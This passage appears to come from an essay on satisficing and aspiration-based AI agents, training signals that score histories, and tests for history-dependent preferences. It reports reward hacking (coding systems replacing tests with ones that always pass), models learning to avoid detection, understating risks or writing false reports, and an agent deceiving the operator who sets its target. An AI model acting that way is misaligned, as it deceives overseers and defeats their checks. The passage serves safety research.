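A moving threshold makes the goal even less bounded. If the threshold started at 50 and doubled after each success, it would reach 51,200 after the tenth. The agent would always have a definite target, but it would never finish, because each success would set a higher one.

### Agents that aim for a target

"At least 50" permits an agent to get as much as it can. Jobst Heitzig and his collaborators design agents that aim for a particular amount instead. In the simplest version, which Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024) present in *Aspiration-based designs 2*, the user chooses a quantity, such as the number of apples in the house, and a target called the aspiration. The agent's task is to make the expected total equal the aspiration, with no preference for more. It proceeds as follows:

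1. For each action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals that the action could still lead to.
2. If its current aspiration lies within that range, it keeps the same aspiration for that action. If not, it uses the nearer end of the range.
3. It picks one action whose aspiration is no higher than the current one and one whose aspiration is no lower. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current aspiration.
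4. It acts and sees what happens. Its new aspiration has the same relative position in the new range as the old one had in the range for the action it took.

In their example, a household robot aims for 2.5 apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets it to the market two times in three and otherwise brings it home with nothing. At the market it must buy either three apples or six. If it takes public transport, the expected total can be from 2 to 4 apples, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If it reaches the market, the range becomes 3 to 6, so its new aspiration is 3.75, again a quarter of the way up. It then buys six apples with probability 1/4 and three with probability 3/4. If it doesn't reach the market, its aspiration falls to 0. On average it brings home two-thirds of 3.75, or 2.5 apples.

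The robot's aspiration also moves, but it follows a very different rule from the threshold agent's. Heitzig and colleagues prove that if the robot's original aspiration is feasible and the robot predicts the world correctly, its expected total will equal that aspiration. Each new aspiration is what the robot still has to aim for to complete its original plan. By contrast, when the threshold agent's threshold rises from 50 to 100, the agent abandons the standard by which it chose the 59.

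We can apply their method to the trader. An agent that aims for an expected 60 keeps L, one that aims for 59 swaps once and then refuses, and one that aims for 58 makes both swaps. The last agent gives away 2 because it has no use for more than 58, so it loses nothing by its own standard. The trader can't push it below its target on average unless he makes an offer it didn't predict.

The goal of making an expected total equal a number does not satisfy all four axioms if outcomes are totals. The robot accepts a gamble between six apples and none that averages 2.5, but it would reject either outcome if it were certain. Like people who would rather toss a coin than choose who gets a kidney, the robot prefers a gamble to either of its prizes, and no utility function on totals can represent that preference. An agent can therefore stick to a plan over time without maximising expected utility.

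Giving up the axioms can also limit effort. Dima and colleagues extend the method to several quantities at once and to ranges of acceptable averages. For example, a user can require that a desirable event have a probability of at least 0.99. An agent with this goal has no reason to go from 0.99 to 0.999, whereas an agent that maximises the expected utility of success always prefers 0.999, all else equal. But the goal violates independence. Certain success and a 0.99 chance of success are both acceptable. If we mix a 1% chance of failure into each, the first becomes a 0.99 chance, which is still acceptable, but the second becomes a 0.9801 chance, which isn't. We could restore the axiom by making the chances part of each outcome, but then we would be writing the user's target into the utility function.

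An acceptable average doesn't rule out extreme actions. Heitzig and colleagues point out that an agent tasked with restoring the Earth's pre-industrial temperature could reach the right average by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm is designed to avoid such extremes by keeping each action's aspiration close to the current aspiration. It also leaves some freedom in how the agent chooses its two candidate actions, and designers can use that freedom for safety.

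Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for this. An agent could prefer actions that resemble those of people doing similar tasks, or avoid situations where a malfunction could make the future very unpredictable. They recommend combining these criteria loosely, with some randomness, because an agent that maximised any one of them would again be optimising a possibly flawed measure.

Their method can even make an "at least" goal more moderate. An agent might begin with a range from its minimum acceptable total to the highest total it could achieve. The algorithm may shrink this range as it carries it forward, so that later ranges end below the maximum then available. The agent then has to avoid maximising where an ordinary satisficer could still do so.

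These guarantees depend on a correct model of a finite environment in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. For systems that learn from experience, Dima and colleagues report only preliminary experiments with a single quantity. In their design, programmers write the rule that updates the aspiration, so they know what it is. They can't be sure of knowing the rule in a system that acquires its goals through training.

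### Training signals that score histories

Whether a trained system keeps a preference about how it reaches a result depends partly on whether training rewards that preference. Barrington proposes absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they might do. For example, an AI doctor could prescribe a painkiller that cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary training rewards the system when the patient recovers and punishes it severely when the patient dies. Barrington would punish the system for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers, because the risk was unacceptable.

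Critics might say that a capable system will drop such a constraint once it recognises that the constraint makes it lose value. Barrington replies that this assumes the training signal responds only to the value of outcomes. If the signal also penalises risk-taking, breaking the constraint lowers the system's reward, so training does not encourage the system to drop it. The same reply applies to the path agent, since training on its path score favours the round trip.

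Barrington also shows that agents with such constraints don't maximise the expected value of outcomes. In his example, Ronnie may take a 1% risk of killing someone, but he must never do something he knows will kill someone. He points a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, firing will kill Amber, but not firing will lead to many other deaths. If an empty one comes up, firing will only scare her. Ronnie ought not to fire if he knows that the chamber is loaded or knows that it is empty. But if he doesn't know, he ought to fire, because the risk is small enough and many lives may depend on it. This violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence.

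Barrington's proposal conflicts with expected utility less than it seems to. His training signal scores the risk that the system took as well as the result, so a system that maximises its average reward maximises an expected utility over outcomes that include the risk. Its choices violate expected utility only if we describe the outcomes without the risk. His defence of absolute constraints is therefore close to the defence of the moving threshold, but it has an advantage, because the training signal gives us a reason, independent of the agent's choices, to think that the description that includes risk is the right one.

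Scoring the route can also make training quicker. As we saw, a signal based on final money would need about 7,200 trials of each strategy to separate keeping L from swapping twice, while a signal that deducts the fees would show the difference in a single trial.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) is more worried about what training will produce in practice. He calls preferences consequentialist if they concern the state of the world after a course of action is over, ideally long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. He strongly expects AI systems far more capable than people to have some consequentialist preferences, because the best way to achieve ambitious things is to want them to happen. He thinks these preferences also make a system dangerous, since they give it a reason to acquire power.

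Much recent training of language models rewards them for answers that a program can check. In Byrnes's view, this selects for success by any means necessary. A coding system, for example, might learn to replace its tests with ones that always pass. He cites complaints from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. These complaints are only weak evidence about what the models prefer, and he presents his account of the trend as oversimplified. Most of his argument concerns a type of AI that nobody has built yet and that would learn everything through reinforcement, without first imitating human text.

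Even so, Byrnes does not think a capable system must care only about results. One of the three arguments he considers for that conclusion is that purely consequentialist systems will defeat all others. He expects a single system to become dominant, and thinks it could prevent rivals from arising without being purely consequentialist. Another argument is that when a system reflects on its preferences, the consequentialist ones will suppress the rest. He has seen no compelling version of this argument. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend has a preference about how to behave, and may devote all her intelligence to it without looking for loopholes.

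He takes the remaining argument more seriously. It holds that training selects for whatever earns the most reward, and that as methods improve, the systems that earn the most will be those that explicitly pursue reward. This is also a problem for Barrington's proposal, because scores can depend only on what the people or programs doing the scoring can detect. Byrnes notes that such scores can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things", and he expects the system to learn the second. An AI doctor punished for taking risks could learn to understate them. Similarly, training that scores the path agent on its reported holdings could teach it to write false reports.

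Barrington is right that training can support a preference over histories, and that coherence arguments don't show that such a preference will disappear. Byrnes gives good reasons to doubt that ordinary training will produce the preference the designer wanted. To get it, the designer needs a training signal that depends on the route, training cases in which a bad route leads to a good result, and a way to check the route without relying on the system's own account. If the signal scores only results, the preference may survive for a while because nothing in training tests it, but the designer has no reason to count on it.

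### Testing for a preference that depends on history

A designer would also like to measure what the finished system prefers. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to measure a related property, whether a system behaves as if it has a goal at all. They ask whether a policy looks more like the solution to a task with rewards or like a random choice of actions. If a classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that the policy came from solving a task, the policy's score is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4.

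They first tested this in 10,000 small, randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. They computed the best policy for half of the environments and used a random policy for the rest. The most useful clue was how often the policy chose to stay in place, since policies that solved a task stayed less often and reached more states.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, on mathematics problems. They scored some versions on one randomly chosen word or word fragment in each text and others on the whole text. The first kind of training is meant to resemble tasks with rare rewards, which require an agent to look further ahead. A classifier using the models' internal activations could usually identify which training a model had received, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera call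 these results preliminary. The results are better evidence about a model's training than about its goals, and Llama-2-7B is far weaker than the models of 2026.

Their method would have trouble with a moving threshold. The rewards in their definition depend on a state, an action and the next state. If the state includes the threshold, such a reward can represent the end-point agent. If the state includes only the agent's holdings, the myopic agent will sometimes keep a sure 59 and sometimes trade it for L in what looks like the same state. The measure would then count part of a simple, predictable rule as randomness.

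A test of consistent choice can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a tester asks a language model to choose between pairs of options and looks for cycles. With three options, random answers produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so a much lower rate suggests that the model has a real ranking. But if every question begins a new conversation, a model with a moving threshold has no past successes that could shift the threshold, so it will seem consistent. If the tester asks all the questions in one conversation without recording what came before each answer, the same model will seem inconsistent.

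The tester can detect the dependence only by offering the same options after different histories. She can then make a few more offers to find out what kind of preference produces it. The table below shows how the three agents in the running example would respond if they knew the offers in advance.

| Offer | Myopic agent | End-point agent | Path agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first swap, with the second offer to follow | accepts | refuses | accepts |
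| Both swaps as one package, for 2 | refuses | refuses | accepts |
| With 59 in hand and no trades to come, keeping the threshold at 50 for a fee of 5 | refuses | accepts | accepts |

No two agents give the same three answers. A model answering at random would match any given column one time in eight, so the tester should repeat the offers with different amounts and wording. The last offer matters most for safety, because an agent that accepts it may also be willing to deceive the operator who sets its target.

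Even a clear pattern would leave some doubt, because a language model's history in such a test is usually only described in its instructions. A model that reads that it has just earned 59 may not respond as it would after earning the money through its own work. The tester should therefore also let the model complete a real task, raise its target, and watch whether it tries to influence the next target.
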